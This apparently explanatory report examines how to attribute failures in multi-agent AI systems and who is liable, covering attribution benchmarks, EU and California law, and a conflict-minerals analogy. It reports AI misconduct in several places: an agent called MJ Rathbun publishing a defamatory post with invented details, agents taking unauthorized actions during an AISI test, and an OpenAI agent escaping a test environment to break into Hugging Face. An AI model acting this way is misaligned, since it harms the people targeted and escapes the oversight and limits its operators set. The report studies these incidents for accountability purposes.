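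Any new group would be building on unfinished work, since ten of the fifteen documents that Kühlewind and Birkholz list as essential to their design appear as works in progress. OAuth may also change. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings that the OAuth group began in September to examine whether its old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement.

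Other organizations are working on related problems. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, among many bodies active on AI, and finds less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation published South's paper on agent identity. The paper recommends that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating their users, according to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026). Darinor, a company that writes about agent security, believes that most agent software still impersonates users.

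## Finding the agent that caused a failure

A complete log can show which agent acted at every step and still leave the cause of a failure unclear. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Another agent made the mistake at step 16, when it left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six.

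Researchers call this problem failure attribution. A person or program has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run. Much of the work builds on Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs. Experts marked one agent and one step in each run.

### What makes a step decisive

The decisive step is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose someone had corrected step t and let the run continue from there. Let Y(t) be 1 if the run would then have succeeded and 0 if it would still have failed. The decisive step is:

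t* = min { t : Y(t) = 1 }

The agent responsible for a failure is the one that took the step that caused it. This definition is counterfactual, meaning it depends on what would have happened if that step had been different.

In the film example, correcting either step 16 or the answer at step 19 would have saved the run, but step 16 counts as the cause because it came first. The retrieval at step 12 does not count because it was not a mistake. An early mistake that another agent later repaired does not count either, because correcting it would leave the cause of the failure in place.

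### How often models find it

The first tests on Who&When compared three ways of asking a language model to find the error in a log. "All-at-once" gives the model the whole log. "Step-by-step" shows it one step at a time. "Binary search" has the model choose which half of the log contains the error, then repeat the choice within that half until one step remains. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the step accuracy reported in 2025 as 25.5% on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other.

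Newer models do only somewhat better with the same methods. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran all three with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All-at-once named the right agent in 60.3% of runs but the right step in only 17.4%. A log has fewer agents than steps, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. Step-by-step named the right step in 28.8% of runs but the right agent in only 45.1%, and used 13 times as much text. Binary search named the right step in 7.1% of runs.

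The better methods of 2026 reorganize the log first. DeFA builds a graph showing which earlier steps each step took information from, picks out suspicious steps and follows their effects to the final result. A model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, DeFA named the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. CoLFA works back from the final result through the handovers and replaces repeated text with references, so it needs only one call to the model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it named the right agent 69.6% of the time and the right step 46.2% of the time.

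The step that caused a failure is much harder to find in long logs. In Who&When, the 126 runs by automatically designed teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 by hand-built teams average 51.6. CoLFA with Sonnet 5.5 found the step in 52.4% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar figures for Claude Opus 5 without the answer, 55.2% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones. On LongRCA, a dataset whose logs average 156 steps, CoLFA's best result was 23.6%.

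Who&When also records only what each agent sent, not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore introduced TraceElephant, which includes the agents' inputs and lets researchers run the agents again. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model together with the software around it. The model named the right agent in 70.8% of TraceElephant's runs but found the right step in only 28.9%, compared with 38.4% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

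The highest scores come from failures that researchers caused on purpose. For *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so they knew the cause without inferring it from the log. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program on these runs to rank steps by the words and parts of words they contain. The method found 90.9% of the inserted errors, but 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally.

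Inserted errors may be easy to spot. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of them after Duan and colleagues hid the content words, so it could hardly have relied on understanding the task. A step's position is also a clue. On agent software RecordRoute had not seen in training, always guessing the last step was right 49.4% of the time, about as often as RecordRoute (49.0%).

| Dataset | Failed runs | Best result for agent | Best result for step |
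|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, natural | 72.3% (Deng and colleagues) | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 218, natural | 70.8% (Su and colleagues) | 38.4% (reinforcement learning, tested by Su and colleagues) |
| LongRCA | 1,140, long | 54.2% (RAFFLES, tested by Luo and colleagues) | 23.6% (Luo and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 6,257, inserted errors | 85.1% (Duan and colleagues) | 90.9% (Duan and colleagues) |

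A tool that finds the right step half the time can help a developer choose where to look first, but it is not accurate enough to decide which company should pay for a ticket.

### When either of two agents could have saved the result

Even a perfect tool could give a disputable answer. Suppose the log of the flight booking contains three steps:

1. The traveler's agent asks the agency's agent for a cheap flight to Denver, for at most $350.
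2. The agency's agent asks the airline's agent for a business-class seat, for at most $350.
3. The airline's agent has instructions to book the cheapest seat whenever the requested one is over the customer's limit. It skips this check and buys a business-class ticket for $1,900.

The agency's agent and the airline's agent have each made a mistake. If an economy seat cost $220, the possible outcomes would be:

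| Agency's agent | Airline's agent | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for business class | Skips the check | $1,900 |
| Asks for economy | Skips the check | $220 |
| Asks for business class | Makes the check | $220 |
| Asks for economy | Makes the check | $220 |

Correcting either mistake saves the result, so Y(2) and Y(3) are both 1. The definition attributes the failure to the earlier step, and so to the agency's agent alone. This is defensible, since the airline's check would not have mattered if the agency's agent had asked for the right seat. But the airline's agent had the last chance to prevent the purchase, and its check existed to catch this kind of request. The airline could reasonably bear part of the blame, so agreement about what happened at each step does not settle who is responsible.

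*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to handle steps that interact. The method corrects the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each correction makes. If the agency's mistake is corrected first, that saves the result and the airline's correction adds nothing. In the other order, the airline's correction gets all the credit, so each gets one half on average. Like the shares in Safe Bilevel Delegation, this split depends on a chosen rule, here that both orders count equally, and a court would apply its own rules on fault.

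Sometimes correcting a single step would not prevent the failure. If the agency's agent had asked for business class and the airline's agent had booked the wrong day, correcting one mistake would still have left the traveler with a bad ticket. Y(t) would be 0 at every step, so the definition would not identify any agent. *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In this example, someone would have to decide whether the wrong day is worse than paying an extra $1,680.

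Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web before writing code. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and might have agreed more often if asked for only the earliest one. Even so, a dataset with one accepted answer per log will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

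### Testing a cause by replay

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. The paper recommends testing explanations by replay, in which an investigator restores the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, changes only that step and lets the agents continue. For the flight, the investigator would send the airline's agent a request for an economy seat and see which ticket it buys.

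A successful replay shows that a correction works, but *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a correction can work without being at the earliest cause. For example, making the airline's agent check the price would also produce a cheap ticket.

One replay is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the airline's agent skips its check only some of the time, so that replaying the original business-class request leads to a cheap ticket 30% of the time. If an investigator corrects some other detail of the request, replays it once and gets a cheap ticket, there was a 30% chance of that result without the correction. If the corrected request gives a cheap ticket in 16 of 20 replays, luck is a poor explanation, because at a true rate of 30%, 16 or more would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 20 replays.

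The useful quantity is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(success with the correction) − P(success without it)

In this case, the estimated effect is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points. To estimate the second probability, the investigator needs separate replays that leave the step unchanged. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how ReplayRCA includes such runs, called placebos. When outcomes are probabilities, whether a run "would have succeeded" is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how large an effect makes a step decisive.

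The restored system also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always matched each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. After the researchers added it, every copy matched the original.

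This test shows that agreement among copies is a poor check, and that comparing only final results would have hidden the problem. It does not show that such mismatches lead to wrong diagnoses, because a fixed program replaced the language model and the final result never changed. Exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on a provider's servers. Investigators would then have to run the changed version repeatedly and compare it with unchanged runs.

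Replay is even harder when the agents belong to different companies. For the flight, investigators would need a copy of the reservation system with that afternoon's seats and prices, and the model each agent was using at the time. All three operators would have to help, including whichever was at fault.

### When no agent checks the whole

Some failures happen because no agent took a necessary action. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. An earlier, formal use of the term refers instead to outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, as in the flight example.

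In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The researchers chose the data so that no program could do both. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, and ran each setup about 30 times per model.

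The teams mostly sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix that harm. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but adjusting for these behaviors reduced the difference to about 4 points. The analysis relies on labels from finished transcripts, which is the weakness Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe. The model that assigned the labels also knew how each run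 had turned out.

Changing the team gave more direct evidence. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. This increased the share of cases caught by the team by 26 percentage points, about the same gain as using a single agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Neither telling all eight coders they were personally responsible nor having them review one another's work closed the gap with a single agent.

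The safety lead worked better with some models than with others, and all the models were Anthropic's. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was only 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly. Combining the lead with the written specification was still the most reliable remedy.

Diffusion of responsibility makes failures hard to attribute because the log may contain no obviously mistaken step. Each coder can finish its own part correctly while nobody tests the whole program. If the manager has named a safety lead, an investigator can at least see whose job the missing test was. In the flight example, no agent had the job of comparing the final ticket with the traveler's original request. Her own agent could be given the job of checking this before anyone pays, and an investigator could then see from the log whether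 it did.

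## An agent with no known operator, and who is liable

Diagnosing a failure requires logs, and often only the operator has them. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent, so he had nobody to ask for its logs.

### The attack

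Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a series of four blog posts about the case. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on the internet with little supervision. It used an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to offer matplotlib a small speed improvement, which Shambaugh declined. His first post, which Longterm Wiki has copied, explains that matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

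The agent replied on GitHub with a link to an 1,100-word post on its own website. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying comment: "Judge the code, not the coder." The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, used personal information found elsewhere online, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post up and kept offering code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent.

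Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. In his third post, Shambaugh contrasts the two episodes. Readers knew who had published the false quotes, the site retracted its article, and the reporter apologized. With the agent's post, there was no identifiable person to hold responsible.

### What outsiders could find out

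The GitHub account displayed crab and lobster emoji, which are common among OpenClaw agents. One reader traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who died in 1943. Another, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to chart the account's activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack was published eight hours in.

A person could hardly have kept up that pace alone, so the chart is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is weaker evidence that the software chose to attack Shambaugh, because the operator could have ordered the attack in a single private message and the public activity would have looked the same. The hours of activity did not reveal the operator's time zone, because the agent was often replying to other people and so was active when they were.

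The agent's own explanations were no help. A comment from its account said that the operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that the agent had deployed itself. Outsiders could identify the account and the kind of software, but not the model, the operator or the instructions.

In July 2026, agents attacked real people and projects during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was running the agents itself and had transcripts of all 122 runs, so it could attribute 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

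### The operator comes forward

Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership without revealing a name, they could show that they controlled one of the agent's accounts by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from that account.

Six days after the attack, the operator anonymously posted a statement on the agent's website. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files, and had its own accounts. The operator's messages to it were mostly a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

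In his fourth post, Shambaugh reports that the operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The only evidence for this is the operator's account. The post names none of the models, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model as unknown. It is also unclear whether the operator switched models to avoid scrutiny or for an ordinary reason such as price. Each provider may have seen more than the claim suggests, because agent software usually resends earlier parts of a conversation with every call.

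The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a plain-text description of its personality that included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down." OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared or changed. If the operator wrote that line, the attack was a foreseeable result of the setup, but if the agent wrote it, the operator's mistake was to leave the agent unsupervised. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked for before the operator came forward, could have shown who wrote the line.

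Shambaugh, who is well informed but working from incomplete evidence, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The timing supports the first explanation. So does the difference in writing style between the operator's statement, which has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, and the agent's posts, which have straight apostrophes. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the soul file, and had six days to prepare a story.

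He argues that the answer changes little for the public, since a tool that lets people easily order personal attacks is as worrying as one that produces them unprompted. The answer could matter a great deal in court, where ordering a defamatory post is worse than failing to supervise the software that wrote it.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The operator held the private messages that could have shown whether anyone ordered the attack.

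### Reaching the operator through the model provider

If the agent used commercial models, each provider had an account for the operator, but it had no way of knowing that the account was behind MJ Rathbun. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two:

1. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive text where the agent will read it. This could be a made-up reference code in a message.
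2. It notes when the agent reads the text.
3. It sends the text and a narrow time window to the model provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for the text and finds the account that sent it to the model.

GitHub could have tried this by putting a code in a reply to MJ Rathbun, which was still reading and answering comments days after the attack. Switching providers would not have protected the operator much, because only one provider needed to have received the reply, though GitHub might have had to ask several.

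Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator is not trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can use software to rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which would destroy any code in it. For these cases, they use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so software that removes those features also makes the agent worse at its job.

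The method works only if the agent is still active, so it would not help with a flight that the agents finished booking last week. It also requires the provider to keep its customers' prompts, and it does not cover models that people run on their own computers. If the operator had bought access through an unofficial reseller, the account would be the reseller's.

The evidence was also split in a far larger case in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

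### Defective products in the European Union

Even with the operator's name, Shambaugh would have needed a law that made the operator liable. Product liability is one candidate, because it can hold several companies in a supply chain responsible without proof that any of them was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends product liability to software. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, while earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

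The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An overpriced ticket is a purely financial loss, so the traveler in the flight example could not use the directive to get her money back. Damage to Shambaugh's reputation would not count either, unless it led to one of the covered harms. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity.

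Suppose instead that the traveler's agent deletes her family photographs while saving her ticket. The company that made the agent would be liable if the agent was defective. The model provider could be liable too. Under the directive, a component includes any digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and a model that an agent calls over the internet fits this description well. A component's maker is liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its being connected.

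The traveler has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She may not have the logs, so once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep this order proportionate and protect trade secrets. In some situations it also presumes part of what she would otherwise have to prove:

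| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

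The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most useful in cases involving agents, because it allows a claim to succeed without a complete technical explanation. The traveler would still have to show that a defect or causal link was likely.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that kept no logs can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. Unless another law requires it to keep records, it might be better off without them. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult limits this advantage, since missing logs can be one reason for the difficulty.

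If the agent's maker and the model provider are both liable, the traveler can claim the full amount from either one. The company that pays can try to recover money from the other under national law. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to her. If the defect came from a later update within the agent maker's control, which could include a change of model, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that its software was sound when she bought it.

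The directive also gives sellers a reason to keep track of their suppliers. If the traveler cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does not answer within a month becomes liable itself. Some online marketplaces have the same duty. Her three-year deadline for suing does not start until she knows, or should know, who the liable company is, but her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

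The rules are least clear for agents that first connect while they are running. The maker of the traveler's agent did not choose the airline's agent, but may have designed its own agent to contact any booking service it found. A court could treat that design as consent to the connection, which would make the airline's agent a component. It could also decide that the maker consented only if it knew which agent its own would connect to.

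### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some of the missing records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or deploy these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 25 assigns duties when several companies supply or change an AI system. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and share necessary information. A company that supplies components for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider about the information and technical access it will give. These rules suit a recruitment company that buys a model from a known supplier,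 but they are harder to apply when an agent finds another agent on the internet and uses it once.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for those inside products that already have EU safety rules. The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the delay to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all four articles.

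Even then, the duties will cover only high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. An agent that books holidays or offers code to volunteers would not normally count as high-risk. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a recruitment agent's log could record every decision without naming the model that made it.

### Companies that blame the AI

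California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation and about other people's share of the fault.

If the flight dispute went to court in California, the airline could not argue that its agent had decided on its own to buy the ticket. It could still argue that the agency's agent had asked for business class. To test that argument, the court would need the messages between the two agents.

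If Shambaugh sued the operator there, AB 316 would rule out the defense that MJ Rathbun had acted alone. Shambaugh would still have to prove defamation, including that the operator was at fault to the degree the law requires. The short private messages would matter again here because they could show what the operator knew and when.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar excuse. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and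 ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt needed very little tracing to win. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and the chatbot was on Air Canada's site. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing which model had produced the answer or who had supplied the model.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt personally read the false statement and relied on it. In the flight example, if the agency's agent had told the traveler's agent that a $1,900 seat was the cheapest available, only software would have read the message. A court would have to decide whether her agent's reliance on it counted as hers.

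### Requiring a log at every handover

Anita Srinivasan, then a graduate law student, argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s site that the law should require better evidence before serious harm occurs. Liability rules assume that someone chose the AI system that acted. When one agent selects others while it runs, no person may have chosen the combination, and the injured person may be unable to show which part caused the harm. She makes three proposals:

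- Every handover between agents should leave a log of which agent acted, its instructions, its output and who developed it.
- Every agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.
- The law should state how developers share liability when their agents combine without a human's direct approval.

Srinivasan overstates some of the legal obstacles. AB 316 denies the autonomy defense to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, though she objects that it does not specify which company loses the defense when three companies' agents interact. Employers can be liable for acts within an employee's job that they never approved, but she describes their liability as depending on whether they authorized the specific action. The harder problem, which she also identifies, is dividing the cost among several companies when nobody recorded what passed between them.

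If her logs showed that the agency's agent had changed the flight request, the traveler could claim a refund from the agency, and the airline could use the same logs to defend itself.

However, her proposals would identify an agent's developer but not its operator. If the agency had bought its agent from a software company and then given it bad instructions, the record would lead the traveler to the software company. In the MJ Rathbun case, people recognized the software as OpenClaw almost immediately, but they didn't know who was running it, and the proposed identity rule would not have revealed that.

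Logging handovers would not have helped Shambaugh much either, since MJ Rathbun dealt with him directly through a website. An operator who can delete a server can also delete its logs, so any useful copy would have to be stored elsewhere.

Even a perfect log does not determine how to divide the cost when two companies' agents both made mistakes. For such cases, Srinivasan suggests in her third proposal that lawmakers could make the companies jointly liable, divide the cost by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears most of the responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

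### Making the deployer pay

The alternative is to hold the deployer liable whatever the trace shows. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, argues that the deployer is responsible because of its control over the agent. The deployer sets the agent's goal, gives it tools and credentials, decides which actions need approval, and chooses which records to keep. Greater autonomy makes it harder to work out what happened, but the deployer still made all those choices.

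Under this rule, the company that decides whether to keep logs pays if it cannot show that someone else was at fault, so it has a reason to keep them. The rule also spares the injured person a technical investigation, which might not find the mistake.

But the flight involves three deployers. If each is liable only for its own agent's mistakes, the traveler still has to find out which agent made the mistake. The law would have to designate one deployer as liable or make all three jointly liable.

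The company hosting her own agent is a reasonable choice to hold liable, because she already has a contract with it. It would owe her the $1,680 she overpaid. If this happened in one of every 1,000 bookings and the host recovered nothing from the other companies, the average cost would be $1.68 per booking, which it could add to its fee. It could also require the agencies it deals with to keep logs and repay it for their mistakes.

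The rule compensates the traveler but does little to improve the agency's agent. If the host cannot prove where the mistake occurred, the agency loses nothing and has less reason to fix its agent. The rule also does not help the traveler if she runs OpenClaw on her own computer, because she would then be the deployer and would have to prove a claim against the agency or the airline in the usual way.

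For an ordinary purchase, it makes more sense to refund the customer first and then use the logs to divide the cost among the companies. Unlike a single traveler, the companies have the records, deal with one another repeatedly, and can spread the cost of occasional mistakes over many bookings. The traveler should still have access to the log of her own instructions, because the host could otherwise claim that she had asked for business class.

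Under deployer liability, it would have been clear that the deployer should pay, but Shambaugh would still have had no way to find that person. He called for rules on both operator liability and tracing agents to their owners, with duties for platforms to enforce them. Such rules could, for example, require GitHub to verify the person behind any account that an agent uses. That would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and an operator could avoid it by presenting the agent as a human.

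The search that Chocron and colleagues propose is less intrusive because it identifies an account only after an authorized request. It could have worked on MJ Rathbun if the operator was telling the truth about using several providers. It couldn't identify someone who ran an open model at home and opened the agent's accounts under a false name, so a court would have no defendant to hold liable.

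## Conflict minerals: tracing metal through smelters

Deployer liability gives the company nearest the customer a reason to find out what happened further along the chain. The United States has tried something similar with metals. Since 2014, companies that sell shares to the public there have had to investigate whether certain metals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or the area around it, where armed groups make money from mines. A phone maker with this duty may be six steps away from the miners.

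### What the law requires

Congress created the duty in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that mainly reformed financial regulation. It hoped that cutting armed groups' income from minerals would put pressure on them to stop fighting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the details in its rule *Conflict Minerals* (2012).

The rule covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from the DRC and nine neighboring countries, including Rwanda and Uganda. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal policy for Congress, has reported on the rule almost every year. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes the process:

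1. The company checks whether any of its products needs one of the four metals, either to work or for the manufacturing process.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers.
3. If it has reason to believe that the metal may have come from one of the ten countries and not from scrap, it carries out due diligence. This means tracing where the metal came from and who handled it, and finding out whether an armed group benefited.
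4. It files a public form each year, with a longer report if it still suspects such an origin after due diligence.

The SEC (2012) said the longer report should name the country of origin, the facilities that processed the metal and any products that are not "DRC conflict free". It should also describe how the company looked for the mine. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to label their products in this way violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then advised companies that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted an audit.

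The rule does not ban buying minerals that fund armed groups. A company generally complies if it investigates properly and reports that it could not find where its minerals came from.

### From a phone to a mine

Tantalum goes mainly into capacitors, small parts that store electric charge in phones, laptops and cars. Its ore is coltan, and mines near Rubaya in the eastern DRC produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda, captured those mines in April 2024. The campaign group Global Witness spent a year investigating where the ore went. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) names companies at each stage, which for a phone maker would be:

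| Tier | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacitor maker | Samsung's plant in the Philippines |
| 2 | Smelter, which turns ore into tantalum powder or wire | Ningxia Orient Tantalum Industry (OTIC), China |
| 3 | International trading company | Traxys, Luxembourg |
| 4 | Exporter | African Panther Resources, Rwanda |
| 5 | Trader who carries ore from the mine | Unnamed smugglers |
| 6 | Miners | Rubaya, DRC |

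The supply chain has six tiers if the phone maker buys capacitors directly, and seven if it buys finished circuit boards. Real chains can be more complicated, since some electronic parts go back and forth between two or three factories before moving on.

Global Witness found evidence for these kinds of links in customs data and interviews with smugglers, but did not trace a single batch of ore from mine to phone. Traxys, African Panther Resources and OTIC have denied handling conflict coltan. Samsung told Global Witness it had no concerns about its dealings with OTIC and cited the smelter's audit.

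### Why the system relies on smelters

Companies chose smelters as the chokepoint because there are few of them and they are the last place where anyone can connect metal to a mine. Smelting breaks that connection by removing the impurities in the ore and mixing ore from different sources. *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (Kim and Davis, 2017) counts 242 smelters and refineries in Apple's supply chain. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between 2023 and September 2025.

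Checking smelters also avoids duplicated work. Researchers have mapped about 2,800 mines in the eastern DRC. If each of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 had to investigate every mine, they would make about 2.8 million checks in total. If they share the results of smelter audits, each smelter needs only one audit, however many companies use its metal.

Electronics companies use a questionnaire to trace metal from the product back to the smelter, and mineral traders use tagged bags to document the ore's route from the mine to the smelter. An audit of the smelter is supposed to connect the two halves of the trail.

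### The questionnaire

Most companies use the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a standard form from an industry group called the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). The phone maker sends it to its suppliers, who send it to their own suppliers, and so on until it reaches a company that buys metal from a smelter. That company enters the smelter's name. Each company then combines the answers it receives and passes them to its customer.

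Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they make. If a capacitor maker buys tantalum from five smelters, a phone maker may get all five names even if the capacitors in its phones contain metal from only one. Global Witness used such lists to link Microsoft, Sony, Toyota and others to smelters that it believes bought conflict coltan. The lists show only that the metal could be in those companies' products.

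GAO estimates that 66% of companies that filed in 2023 had trouble with complex supply chains or lacked information about particular products. About 43% reported incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to fill in the form because they had not manufactured anything.

The lists have also become harder for outsiders to see. According to Global Witness, Apple and several other companies stopped naming the smelters in their supply chains in their 2024 reports to the SEC.

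### The smelter audit

RMI also runs the main audit program, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors review a smelter's management and purchasing practices, and RMI publishes a list of the smelters that pass. An estimated 79% of companies that filed in 2023 used data from this or a similar program.

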